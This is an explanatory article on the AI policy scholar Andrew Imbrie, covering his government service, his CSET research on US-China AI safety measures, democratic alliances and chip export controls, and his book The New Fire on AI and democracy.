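# Andrew Imbrie's AI policy research and government service

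## Imbrie's career and the government posts he held

Andrew Imbrie is an American foreign policy specialist who works on artificial intelligence and international security. He holds the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where he is an associate professor of the practice, a title for teachers who come from professional life. Before that he worked for a Senate committee, wrote speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry, researched AI at a Georgetown policy centre and advised American diplomats at the United Nations. He wrote *Power on the Precipice* (2020), on American foreign policy, and co-wrote *The New Fire* (2022), on AI and democracy, with the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan. He publishes as Andrew, but his profile at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service is under the name William Imbrie.

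Imbrie wrote most of his research with co-authors and did most of his government work as staff for a more senior official, so his own contribution to either is hard to determine from a list of titles.

### The Senate, the State Department and Carnegie

Imbrie is the son of a US Foreign Service officer and has lived in Amman, Paris, London, Brussels and Rome. He earned an undergraduate degree in the humanities at Connecticut College, then a master's in 2010 and a doctorate in international relations in 2014, both at Georgetown.

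*Dr. Andrew Imbrie*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the clearest chronological account of his early posts. CNAS is a Washington think tank that gave him a fellowship for rising national security specialists in 2018. The first post it lists is on the professional staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which oversees the State Department and considers treaties and ambassadors' nominations before the full Senate votes. Professional staff members are policy specialists who prepare hearings, draft bills and press government agencies for answers on the senators' behalf. CNAS gives no dates for this job, but it came before 2013, when Imbrie moved to the State Department. John Kerry, who had chaired the committee, moved there the same year as secretary of state.

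From 2013 to 2017 Imbrie served on the department's policy planning staff and wrote speeches for Kerry. The staff, a small office created in 1947, gives the secretary longer-range strategic advice than the regional bureaus have time for. He finished his doctorate while he worked there. A secretary of state's speech can publicly commit a government, and *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study Imbrie wrote with Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines when such commitments are believable.

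When Kerry left office, he became "Visiting Distinguished Statesman" at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Imbrie joined him there as a fellow and as Kerry's senior adviser. Imbrie also taught speechwriting at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service from 2016 to 2019, according to a faculty notice from the school, so he began teaching during his last year or so at the State Department.

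### CSET, the AI commission and a first book

These posts had little to do with AI, but that changed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre that Georgetown founded in January 2019. A private funder provided $55 million, according to *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*, a news report that the website Webiography reposted in 2024. The first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research-funding arm from 2015 to 2018. He said of the new centre, "There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply." MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted a description of CSET's purpose that included "nonpartisan analysis to the policy community". Georgetown University's profile of Dewey Murdick, who later led the centre, also emphasises data-driven analysis for decision-makers.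 By May 2026 Helen Toner was interim executive director, according to the programme of the FP4A Summit, a foreign policy conference.

Two technical ideas recur in the centre's work and Imbrie's. The first is machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, in which a system adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples it trains on, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The second is computing power, or compute, which means the chips and machines needed to train a system and then run it. Compute comes up often in foreign policy because chips are physical goods that a few firms make and governments can withhold.

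Imbrie joined CSET as a senior fellow and was publishing there by the end of 2019. His research included *Agile Alliances* (2020), a report on democratic cooperation over AI that he wrote with Tarun Chhabra and other colleagues. According to his CSET biography, he also advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) while at the centre. Congress created this temporary commission in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for national security and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners signed the recommendations. Imbrie was an adviser, not a commissioner, and CSET does not specify which parts of the commission's work he advised on.

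Yale University Press published his first book, *Power on the Precipice: The Six Choices America Faces in a Turbulent World*, during the same period. It is mainly about American leadership at a time of turbulence abroad and polarisation at home, rather than AI. According to CSET's summary, Imbrie drew on his years with Kerry, interviews with leaders and comparisons of how other nations rose and fell, and concluded that the United States must adapt to a changing distribution of power and compete more wisely. CSET's report on the online launch says Imbrie called butter and guns "a perennial debate for a great power", because a country's resources have limits while its ambitions may have none, so its leaders have to choose. In an endorsement of the book, the political scientist Bruce Cronin took its main idea to be that American choices can either arrest decline or speed it up. On that reading,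 Imbrie sees decline as a risk that policy can manage, and differs both from writers who treat it as settled and from those who deny it. Kerry also endorsed the book, but praise from a former employer is weak evidence of how well the argument holds up.

### Who went to the White House

The Biden administration recruited heavily from CSET when it took office in January 2021. Imbrie was among those who went into government, but he did not go to the White House. The government posts listed in his CSET and School of Foreign Service biographies include none there.

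Three of his CSET colleagues did hold one. Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security. CSET described the job at the time as assessing America's competitive position in emerging technology. Brookings, a think tank where Chhabra had also been a fellow, said the post was at the National Security Council, the staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Matheny, CSET's founding director, served as both deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, and coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council.

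Buchanan, Imbrie's co-author, served in the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to the author biography *Ben Buchanan* at the bookseller AbeBooks. His titles included special adviser on AI and director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. He had earlier been an assistant director at the science office. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other outside bodies, the Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Examiner criticized the arrangement on the grounds that both men had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, which some people regard as a conflict of interest.

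Imbrie was on leave "while serving in the State Department", according to the author note in *The New Fire*, the book he wrote with Buchanan. Buchanan was on leave to serve at the White House science office. A reader might mistakenly credit Imbrie with part of Buchanan's White House record, because the co-authors left the same centre for the same administration and the note covers both in one paragraph.

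### At the US Mission to the United Nations

According to his later biographies, Imbrie held that State Department job at the US Mission to the United Nations, where he was senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology policy to the ambassador and deputy ambassador. The mission is part of the State Department and works much like an embassy, but to the United Nations instead of a host country. The ambassador speaks and votes for the United States in the General Assembly and in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

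Linda Thomas-Greenfield was ambassador from February 2021, and Richard Mills was her deputy when the United Nations issued its directory of diplomatic missions in December 2021. The directory gives a fair idea of an adviser's rank. Below the ambassadors are ministers counsellor, some of whom cover a region such as Africa or the Near East, then counsellors, and then well over a hundred people with the plain title of adviser. Zach Vertin, whom Brookings had announced as senior adviser to the ambassador, is listed among these advisers. Two officials with the rank of ambassador also have "senior adviser" in their titles, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of seniority, but Imbrie's position was closer to Vertin's than to theirs.

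An adviser in such a post follows a subject closely, briefs the ambassador before meetings, helps prepare remarks and keeps in touch with the offices in Washington that set the government's position. The ambassador then speaks and votes on instructions from Washington. In 2021 and 2022, a working group open to all member states was negotiating in New York over how governments should behave in cyberspace. Those talks were an obvious subject for the cyber half of Imbrie's brief, but whether he worked on them is unknown. The biographies at CSET and Georgetown give his title and the officials he advised, and Lawfare's *Andrew Imbrie* gives only his title. None connects him with a particular negotiation, speech or resolution.

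Imbrie most likely started his UN post in 2021 or early 2022 and left by the fall of 2022, though no biography gives the dates. The end date is fairly firm. An undated Georgetown faculty notice welcomed him that fall as "returning from" the post. The notice also mentions a colleague's work on the 2022 assessment of the ozone layer and another colleague's 2021 to 2022 fellowship, which places it in the fall of 2022. The start date is less certain. Buchanan and Imbrie finished *The New Fire* before either of them entered government, and Imbrie was already on leave when the author note was written. The UN directory of December 2021 does not list him, which might mean he had not yet arrived, but this is weak evidence because the directory omits some mission staff.

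If so, he was probably at the mission in May 2022, when the United States held the Security Council's rotating presidency and the council met to discuss digital technologies. This was his subject, and an ambassador would want a technology adviser for such a meeting. According to the United Nations record, a briefer described how the organisation itself was using these tools. In Yemen, for example, the UN mission supporting the Hodeidah agreement had combined mapping software with satellite technology to monitor a ceasefire. The briefer also said digital tools had improved early warning of crises and the placement of humanitarian supplies. The overlap in dates makes it plausible that Imbrie had a role, but no source shows that he helped plan the meeting or write the American remarks.

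Imbrie had left government and returned to teaching more than a year before the UN General Assembly adopted a better-known US-led initiative, a resolution on AI, in March 2024.

### The chair at Georgetown

Imbrie, who was teaching speechwriting at the School of Foreign Service in 2016, later returned there in the Gracias Chair. He remained a CSET affiliate, a looser tie than his earlier senior fellowship. In the faculty notice, he described using the centre's material in class, including its newly launched Emerging Technology Observatory, and working with its data scientists to build course modules on how AI affects policy and strategy decisions. He wanted his students to come away with "an appreciation for nonpartisan, data-driven research".

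## Research on rival powers and democratic alliances, 2019 to 2021

Imbrie's early research at CSET covered both the United States' competitors in AI and the countries it might enlist as partners. He and his co-authors wanted the U.S. government to keep some technology from China while working with China to prevent accidents. These aims are in tension throughout most of the work.

### Safety measures for rivals

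In December 2019 Imbrie and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, published a CSET brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. They worried that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces might rush unreliable AI systems into service to get ahead of one another. They gave the example of Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. If a fault sent such a drone into another country's waters, the government there might mistake it for an attack.

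They proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. A shorter version from CSET begins with agreement on definitions, because Chinese discussions of AI safety cover social stability as well as technical reliability, and officials could easily use the same words for different things. The next steps would be joint reviews of existing safety research and unofficial talks, either among outside experts (Track 2) or between experts and officials (Track 1.5).

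The more ambitious proposals involve governments and armed forces. The three countries would develop shared standards for testing and evaluating whether systems work reliably and as intended. They would add AI safety to existing US-China and US-Russia talks on cyber security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability, and might eventually discuss testing in meetings between their militaries. Shared tests could cover, for example, whether a system can distinguish military from civilian targets (Gupta, 2020, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*). Governments could also compare how they weigh false alarms against missed threats, since a system tuned never to miss an attack will sometimes report one that isn't happening.

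Rivals might accept all this because an accident with one side's weapon can hurt both. Military planners also tend to assume the worst about an opponent, so knowing something about how the other side tests its systems could stop them from mistaking a malfunction for a deliberate act. The Cold War precedent in the shorter version is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks and offered to share them.

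The analogy is imperfect because a better way of testing an AI weapon might give commanders the confidence to deploy it sooner, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more useful in war. Imbrie and Kania acknowledged this trade-off but left for later research how much different countries care about reliability when they field weapons. The effect of safety help depends largely on the answer. It mostly prevents accidents if a military would deploy an unreliable system anyway, but it speeds up a competitor if doubts about reliability are holding that military back. Russia had already tried out unmanned and possibly autonomous weapons in Syria, which weakly suggests that it would deploy unreliable systems anyway. As a safeguard, Imbrie and Kania proposed starting with small exchanges and seeing whether the other side gave anything in return.

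A later paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), sets out four risks of cooperating with a rival and assesses areas of safety research against them. It rates verification, which includes ways to confirm what another party's AI system is or does, as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation.

### The US-China channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to measures resembling part of the 2019 plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that the White House had announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same two commitments in *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their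 militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The announcements differ from the 2019 plan in some large ways. Russia is not a party. The announcements also contain no shared testing standards, which were the part of the plan most likely to catch a fault before deployment. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Imbrie and Kania also wanted AI safety included in the strategic and nuclear talks, but the preparatory AI discussions in 2026 took place during economic and trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the push for the channel.

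Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Sending a warning also means admitting a failure, and without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its own incident doesn't count.

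Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University on AI and national security began in October 2019, two months before Imbrie and Kania's brief came out, according to Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. The brief should therefore not be treated as the origin of the later agreement between the US and Chinese governments. By January 2025, the two governments had held a round of official AI talks and agreed to limit AI in the control of nuclear weapons, according to Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren based their proposal on an existing arrangement for military talks about incidents at sea. They found that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit, which is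 close to the advice Imbrie and Kania gave.

It is uncertain how much more is possible. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a survey in which experts rated twelve possible topics for official talks. The specialists on US-China relations mostly thought the topics valuable, but gave only two better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

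### Who leads, and how people talk about it

Governments that believe they are losing a race are less likely to slow down for safety. Two strands of Imbrie's work examined that belief.

Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that no single formula can show which country leads in AI. They compared the United States and China on chips, data and algorithms, and on what helps a country use them, such as skilled workers, research funding and immigration. The United States was ahead in chips and top researchers. Neither country had a general advantage in data, because its value depends on the application. New algorithms gave no country a lasting lead, because researchers shared so much of their work openly. China was strong in commercial applications and was training people at a pace the United States might not match.

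The other strand of research was about phrases such as "AI arms race". For CSET's *Mainframes*, Imbrie and his colleagues searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for language that presented AI as a contest. The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. The researchers thought reporting had become more varied.

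A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), complicated the earlier finding. The researchers searched over seven million articles, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and looked for four ways of framing the subject: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, and they concluded that general news outlets had converged on it. They feared this could undermine cooperation on standards and safety.

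The evidence for convergence is thin. Those 1,702 occurrences are about 1.4% of the AI articles, and more than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames. The method searched for words such as "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, supplied 380 of the competition results, more than a fifth. The authors noted that the frame covers rivalry between businesses as well as between states, so the count is a poor measure of how often journalists describe a race between Washington and Beijing.

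### The case for alliances

Imbrie's fullest statement of his views on partners in this period is *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, February 2020), a report on how the United States could work with other countries to promote a "democratic way of AI". They wanted to counter digital authoritarianism, the use and export of surveillance and censorship technology by authoritarian governments. They cited an estimate that more than 100 countries buy such technology from China and Russia, receive training in it or imitate their methods.

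They expected cooperation to involve three trade-offs. One is between capability and dependency. Partners bring talent, data, chips and money, but relying on them requires compromise and creates weak points. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States has used it to strengthen sanctions on Iran. Such power over other members gives them a reason to leave, and China is exploring alternatives.

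Another trade-off is between competition and cooperation. The United States competes with its allies for researchers and industry, and it needs to cooperate with China and Russia on safety and crisis management. The last trade-off, which the 2019 brief also addressed, is between safety and speed. A country that tests its systems carefully may fear falling behind one that doesn't. The authors again recommended joint work on testing with Chinese experts, this time alongside Europeans.

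Their strategy has three parts, which they call defend, network and project, and ten initiatives.

To defend, the United States and its partners would:

- share information on the transfer of sensitive technology to China and align their visa checks,
- coordinate their screening of foreign investment,
- use export controls to exploit "chokepoints" in the supply of chips, meaning stages of production that only a few countries control.

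The network group has five initiatives. Governments would pool non-sensitive data, such as weather records and maintenance data from military aircraft. They would also invest in privacy-preserving machine learning, which learns from data without exposing personal information. In federated learning, for instance, a model trains on data where it is stored, and only the resulting updates are sent elsewhere. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data it cannot read. The other three initiatives are compatible military software, joint research funding and exchanges of AI researchers.

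The partners would project influence by setting international standards for AI and helping developing countries build digital networks. Chinese equipment is often cheaper, and the authors accepted that appeals to privacy alone would not persuade countries to pay more. They proposed that a group of countries coordinate credit for European mobile networks and invest in next-generation networks.

### How the authors chose partners

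Much of *Agile Alliances* is about which countries suit which initiative. The authors started with 38 countries and jurisdictions that, by their criteria, had a defence relationship with the United States and an AI strategy or plans for one. The 38 include the United States, China and Hong Kong for comparison (according to an endnote), which leaves 35 possible partners. The authors assembled 84 metrics and used between 5 and 15 for each initiative. They combined these into composite scores for capability and for compatibility with American interests and values, varied the weights by initiative, and named the six countries with the highest averages as "optimal partners".

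On technology transfer, for example, the authors looked for countries that produce a lot of valuable research, have many routes by which it could reach China, and are able and willing to act. Some of their figures follow.

| Country | Chinese students | AI and computer vision patents | AI experts, from LinkedIn | Chinese professional associations | Official reports concern about transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
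| Germany | 27,765 | 308,328 | 626 | 46 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 96,543 | 106,790 | 1,861 | 16 | Don't know |
| Japan | 79,375 | 558,673 | 204 | 14 | Don't know |
| Canada | 66,161 | 57,116 | 1,154 | 23 | No response |
| France | 24,788 | 138,218 | 797 | 17 | Yes |
| Australia | 128,498 | 27,424 | 657 | 8 | Yes |

The result depends heavily on the weights, which are not shown with the figures. Japan ranks first of the six by patents and Australia last, but Australia ranks first by Chinese students. Some of the columns are also doubtful measures of anything related to espionage. Imbrie and colleagues called the student and association counts "crude" and noted that few Chinese students knowingly take part in industrial espionage. The student figures include undergraduates, although graduate students and postdoctoral researchers account for most technology transfer through universities. The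 association count came from searches on Google and Baidu and mixes groups that seek out foreign technology with purely social clubs. Japan's count of 204 experts probably depends more on who uses LinkedIn than on Japanese research.

The scores suggest that these six countries have much to protect and are worth talking to, but they can't show that Canada is a better partner than, say, South Korea or the Netherlands, which the paper describes as having relevant expertise.

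The method mostly selects large, familiar allies. Britain and Japan each appear on nine of the ten initiatives' lists, and Germany on eight. Many of the metrics are totals, such as numbers of patents or dollars of spending, which favour big economies and can outweigh values. India is listed as an optimal partner for privacy-preserving machine learning because its researchers publish so much, even though it has by far the worst internet freedom score of the six countries on that list.

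### What fifteen officials can show

Some of the compatibility metrics came from a survey. In October and November 2019, the authors contacted 60 officials from 27 countries and the European Union, and 15 of them, from 11 countries and the EU, completed it. Respondents rated the United States' commitment to responsible AI at an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for their own governments or institutions and 3.8 for China.

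The gap between the United States and China is wide enough to suggest a real difference in how these officials saw the two. The gap of 0.6 between the United States and the officials' own side is too small to mean much with 15 people. The finding that 80% of officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI is also weak evidence, because it represents only 12 people. Even with a random sample of 15, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 55% and 93%, and this sample was not random. The authors found some officials through referrals, and officials well disposed to Washington may have been more willing to answer.

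One official's answers are also weak evidence of a government's views. Two French officials took part, and only one of them seems to have been among the three who expressed doubts about American reliability. No one from Canada or India replied, so those countries' places on the lists are based entirely on other data. A third of officials did not know whether their government worried about foreign researchers in sensitive fields. The paper presents this as an opportunity for American leadership, but the officials may just have worked in departments that did not handle the issue.

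The survey is more useful for the complaints it recorded from officials, who mentioned industrial competition, weak American data privacy protection, uncertainty about whom to contact in Washington and the American desire to "win" against China. The sample was too small to show how common these views were, but some officials in friendly governments held them.

### Chips, before and after the export controls

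Later policy resembles the chip initiative more than the others. In 2020 China was importing more than $260 billion worth of semiconductors a year and could not make the most advanced ones. Making them requires photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Apart from the United States, only Japan and the Netherlands could produce the high-end versions of these machines. Imbrie and colleagues recommended that Washington work with both countries to restrict such equipment, and then agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling China finished AI chips. The goal was to keep China dependent on imports.

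In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. These measures closely match the report in their choice of partners and equipment, but less closely in their aim, because refusing to sell the best chips gives up some of the dependence that the report was meant to preserve.

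There was little sign of this in the survey. Only the Italian and South Korean officials thought tighter rules on trade in chip-making equipment were somewhat likely. The Japanese official did not, and the Dutch officials had not replied.

The report could have influenced the policy at least through Tarun Chhabra, a co-author who joined the National Security Council staff less than a year later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also lists CSET among several organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI. But the report's chip proposals relied on a December 2019 paper by another CSET researcher, Saif Khan, and the idea was already in use. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai described how the United States had cut off the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from vital equipment in October 2018, virtually forcing it to halt production.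 The similarity between the proposals and the policy is alone weak evidence that Imbrie or his co-authors changed anything.

In their January 2020 brief, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai wrote that when the United States had restricted exports alone and substitutes existed, China had typically found a way around the restrictions quickly. Controls shared with Japan and the Netherlands leave fewer substitutes, which helps explain why the choice of partners mattered. But the three also warned that overusing export controls could help foreign competitors or lead American companies to move their operations abroad. Earlier American restrictions on Chinese technology companies had already made China more determined to develop its own technology, and coordination among allies does not remove that incentive.

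### The objection to a democratic bloc

A plan to organise democracies against authoritarian technology could split the world into rival systems, each with its own standards and suppliers, and force countries that trade with both sides to choose between them. Imbrie and his colleagues saw some of this danger, warning that geopolitical competition could harm standard-setting. They also noted that some partners hesitated to ban the Chinese company Huawei for fear of losing Chinese investment and customers.

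They replied that the arrangement need not be a bloc. The United States would work with different groups of countries on different problems, keep talking to China and Russia about safety, and offer partners something of value, such as shared data and research money. They considered the officials' complaints "specific but not insurmountable". The criteria for the original list of countries were defence ties and an AI strategy, not democracy, so it included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, though none of them became an optimal partner.

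This reply is fairly convincing for the data, research and testing proposals, which a country can join without giving up much, but much weaker for chips. The authors suggested that countries might be more willing to accept controls if they sold a large share of their chips to the United States. But by their own figures, Taiwan sent 47.8% of its chip exports to China and 2.3% to the United States, and South Korea sent 51.5% to China and 1.7% to the United States.

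## The New Fire and its argument about AI and democracy, 2022

In *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*, Imbrie and Ben Buchanan examined whether AI helps authoritarian governments more than democratic ones, a question *Agile Alliances* had left mostly open. MIT Press published the book on 8 March 2022. Both men were in government by then, but they had finished writing it before taking those jobs. According to the author note, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces, the views are theirs alone. The book is therefore a poor guide to Biden administration policy.

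### Fire rather than electricity

Buchanan and Imbrie compared AI to fire. According to a review from the IET, a British engineering institution, they found the common comparison to electricity too comforting, because people have had two centuries to make electricity safe and cheap. Fire can heat a house or burn it down, and armies have long used it as a weapon. It also accelerates, and *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, their summary of the book, likens the growth of AI's three inputs to a spreading wildfire.

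Those inputs are data (the examples a system learns from), algorithms (the procedures it uses to learn) and computing power. Which of them is scarcest matters for policy. If data were scarcest, a country with a huge population and weak privacy rules would have an advantage, but if computing power is, the advantage goes to whoever controls the supply of chips.

Buchanan had already argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In late 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that events had supported this view (*Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*), though he is not a neutral judge, since he helped bring in the chip export controls that rest on it. Imbrie was more tentative when Bocconi University interviewed him for the 2024 Italian edition. He mentioned the debate over whether more data and computing power were bringing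 diminishing returns, and added that people make the choices behind all three inputs.

Imbrie also called metaphors "imperfect devices" and defended the comparison of AI to fire only for the near and medium term. The comparison conveys how widely the outcomes could vary but gives no reason to expect a good one, so the book's case for democracies has to rest on other arguments.

### Evangelists, warriors and Cassandras

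The authors sort opinion about AI into three outlooks. Evangelists want to develop it for everyone's benefit and expect it to greatly advance science. The authors' best example is AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a single shape could take a doctoral student years. DeepMind started on the problem in 2016 and had solved it by 2020. Evangelists fear that governments will use AI for war.

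Warriors expect AI to help deter and win wars. They fear that a rival with fewer scruples, usually China, will gain that advantage first. Cassandras are named after the Trojan priestess whose accurate prophecies nobody believed. Buchanan and Imbrie say Cassandras think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its promoters do, and mainly fear that people will trust AI systems that then fail.

Imbrie told Bocconi University that the three outlooks overlap and are all legitimate. For instance, a general can want AI weapons and also want them thoroughly tested. But the scheme seems to leave out people who fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, a common worry by 2026. The Cassandras are also alarmed about AI, but they have a low opinion of the technology.

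### Failures, weapons, hacking and lies

A chapter on failure comes before the chapters on conflict. Some systems absorb bias from their data, such as a résumé-screening tool that Amazon scrapped after it learned to mark down women. Others get the right answer for a bad reason. One system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, because one hospital's patients were generally sicker. Another, for skin cancer, relied on whether the photograph included a ruler, since dermatologists tended to measure the lesions that worried them.

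People caught both faults before anyone used the systems on patients, but the authors point out that nobody knows how many similar faults have gone unnoticed. The problem is worse in war, because a military can rarely test a system on realistic examples of the next conflict.

Buchanan and Imbrie describe drones that loiter over a battlefield and missiles that can select their own targets. Many military thinkers expect combat to become too fast for people to direct. Warriors and Cassandras disagree about whether testing and supervision can make such weapons safe enough, and the weapons also raise the moral question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill. *The New Fire* contrasts Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse military imagery with AI, with China's policy of civil-military fusion. Google withdrew from Maven after its employees protested, whereas the Chinese Communist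 Party can compel a company to help.

Buchanan and Imbrie note that some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record already ran largely without human direction. They expect AI to help attackers find software flaws, move faster and deceive defenders. Later evidence supports this. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, told Schneider about a report by the company that attributed to China a set of intrusions in which AI carried out key steps autonomously. He also thought defenders might eventually gain more than attackers if developers could use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it.

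The New Fire's main evidence on disinformation is a 2021 test in which AI wrote propaganda aimed at American racial, religious and political divisions and changed some readers' opinions. The book also reports a worry that realistic fake videos will make people doubt genuine ones.

### The false alarm of 1983

A Cold War case best shows how the authors think about automation. They describe it in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *The New Fire* on the website Engadget.

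In the fall of 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Moscow bunker when the Soviet early warning system reported an incoming missile. He waited, and the system reported two more, then another two, and gave the attack its highest confidence rating. Petrov checked with other stations and put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. Protocol required him to go by the computer, but he phoned the duty officer and reported a malfunction. He learned that he was right only after 23 minutes, the time a missile would have needed to reach the city. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud had caused the satellites' false alarm.

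Buchanan and Imbrie draw three themes from Petrov's story: leaders want speed, automation seems to provide it, and automated systems fail. The story also counts against the view that keeping a person in the loop is enough. Petrov had a civilian education, unlike the other officers at his station, and he believed that most of them would have reported an attack. Buchanan and Imbrie write that a report would surely have led to a Soviet launch, but the evidence doesn't support that certainty, since the country's leaders would still have had to order it.

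Within two years, the Soviet Union had given machines a larger role. Its Perimeter system, known as the Dead Hand, monitored signs of a nuclear strike such as tremors and radiation. If it detected them and could not reach the General Staff, it bypassed the normal chain of command and left the decision to launch to a junior officer in a bunker. This made some strategic sense, because an enemy gains little by killing a country's leaders if retaliation follows anyway.

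Some American strategists have proposed a modern equivalent. The idea appeals to some warriors, while evangelists want AI kept away from nuclear weapons altogether. The authors think the Cassandras have the most concrete objections. Petrov's computer did not use machine learning, so its error reveals little about how often a neural network would be wrong. But real nuclear attacks are too rare to supply training examples, and success at Go or protein folding is no evidence that a system can recognise an attack. AI could also make a first strike more tempting by helping to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, which would increase the pressure to respond quickly.

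### Why AI need not favour autocracies

Buchanan and Imbrie think political choices will shape what AI does, and that democracies can influence where it goes next because their economies are more inventive. They reject as too fatalistic the pessimistic view that autocrats will use AI to watch their citizens and will build weapons that democracies hesitate to build. In the Bocconi interview, Imbrie added that democratic governments answer to their citizens and can correct their mistakes, and that their partnerships with one another tend to last longer than those between autocracies.

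*The New Fire* argues that democracies should agree on norms for using AI, guard against bias, protect civil liberties and bring AI into their armed forces in ways consistent with democratic values. It also recommends changes to American education and immigration. By 2024 Imbrie was also recommending tools to authenticate images and video, lessons in media literacy, incident reporting and shared methods of testing.

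These are decent reasons to think that democracies can keep up with autocracies, but they are weaker as a response to the worry about surveillance. An autocrat can use AI to stay in power at home even if every important advance happens abroad, and inventive democracies may end up selling autocrats the tools.

### What reviewers thought

Andrew Robinson, writing in Nature, called the book an "authoritative, coruscating analysis", though the quote comes from the publisher's publicity, and publishers choose the most favorable lines. James Voorhees, a cyber analyst who reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief, considered it a "necessary corrective" to alarmist writing about AI and China.

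Voorhees also had the sharpest criticisms. He thought *The New Fire* understated both the obstacles to Xi Jinping's plans for Chinese innovation and how much was happening in cyber defence. He wrote that some of its proposals on education and immigration had been tried before and that others were politically impractical. The last point is the most serious, because the book's case for democracies depends on their making these changes.

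John Ringquist, an army officer who reviewed *The New Fire* for *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2024, found the chapters on hacking and deception the most useful. He observed that Buchanan and Imbrie assume autocracies will have fewer qualms about letting machines kill. Neither author seems to have published a reply to these reviews.

### The lead in AI models

The New Fire's claim that democracies can determine where AI goes next has held up fairly well. In late 2026 American companies have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But this is mostly evidence about one democracy, and some of the lead may come from denying China chips rather than from the inventiveness that the book credits to open societies.

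Buchanan did not think the lead was enough. He told Schneider that the United States is competing with China to build the best models, to spread them around the world and to put them to use in national security. It could build the best models and still fall behind, as Britain and France did when they invented the tank and Germany later made better use of it. He also said he would like to know how closely Chinese technology companies really work with the state. The contrast between Maven and civil-military fusion depends heavily on the answer.

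### Maven and the school in Minab

A few months later, the US armed forces were using AI on a very large scale. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the programme Google had left, combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, Brian Hudson cited Reuters reporting that Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. The Pentagon got the technology it wanted despite Google's refusal, so American companies' freedom to refuse military work was a smaller handicap than warriors feared.

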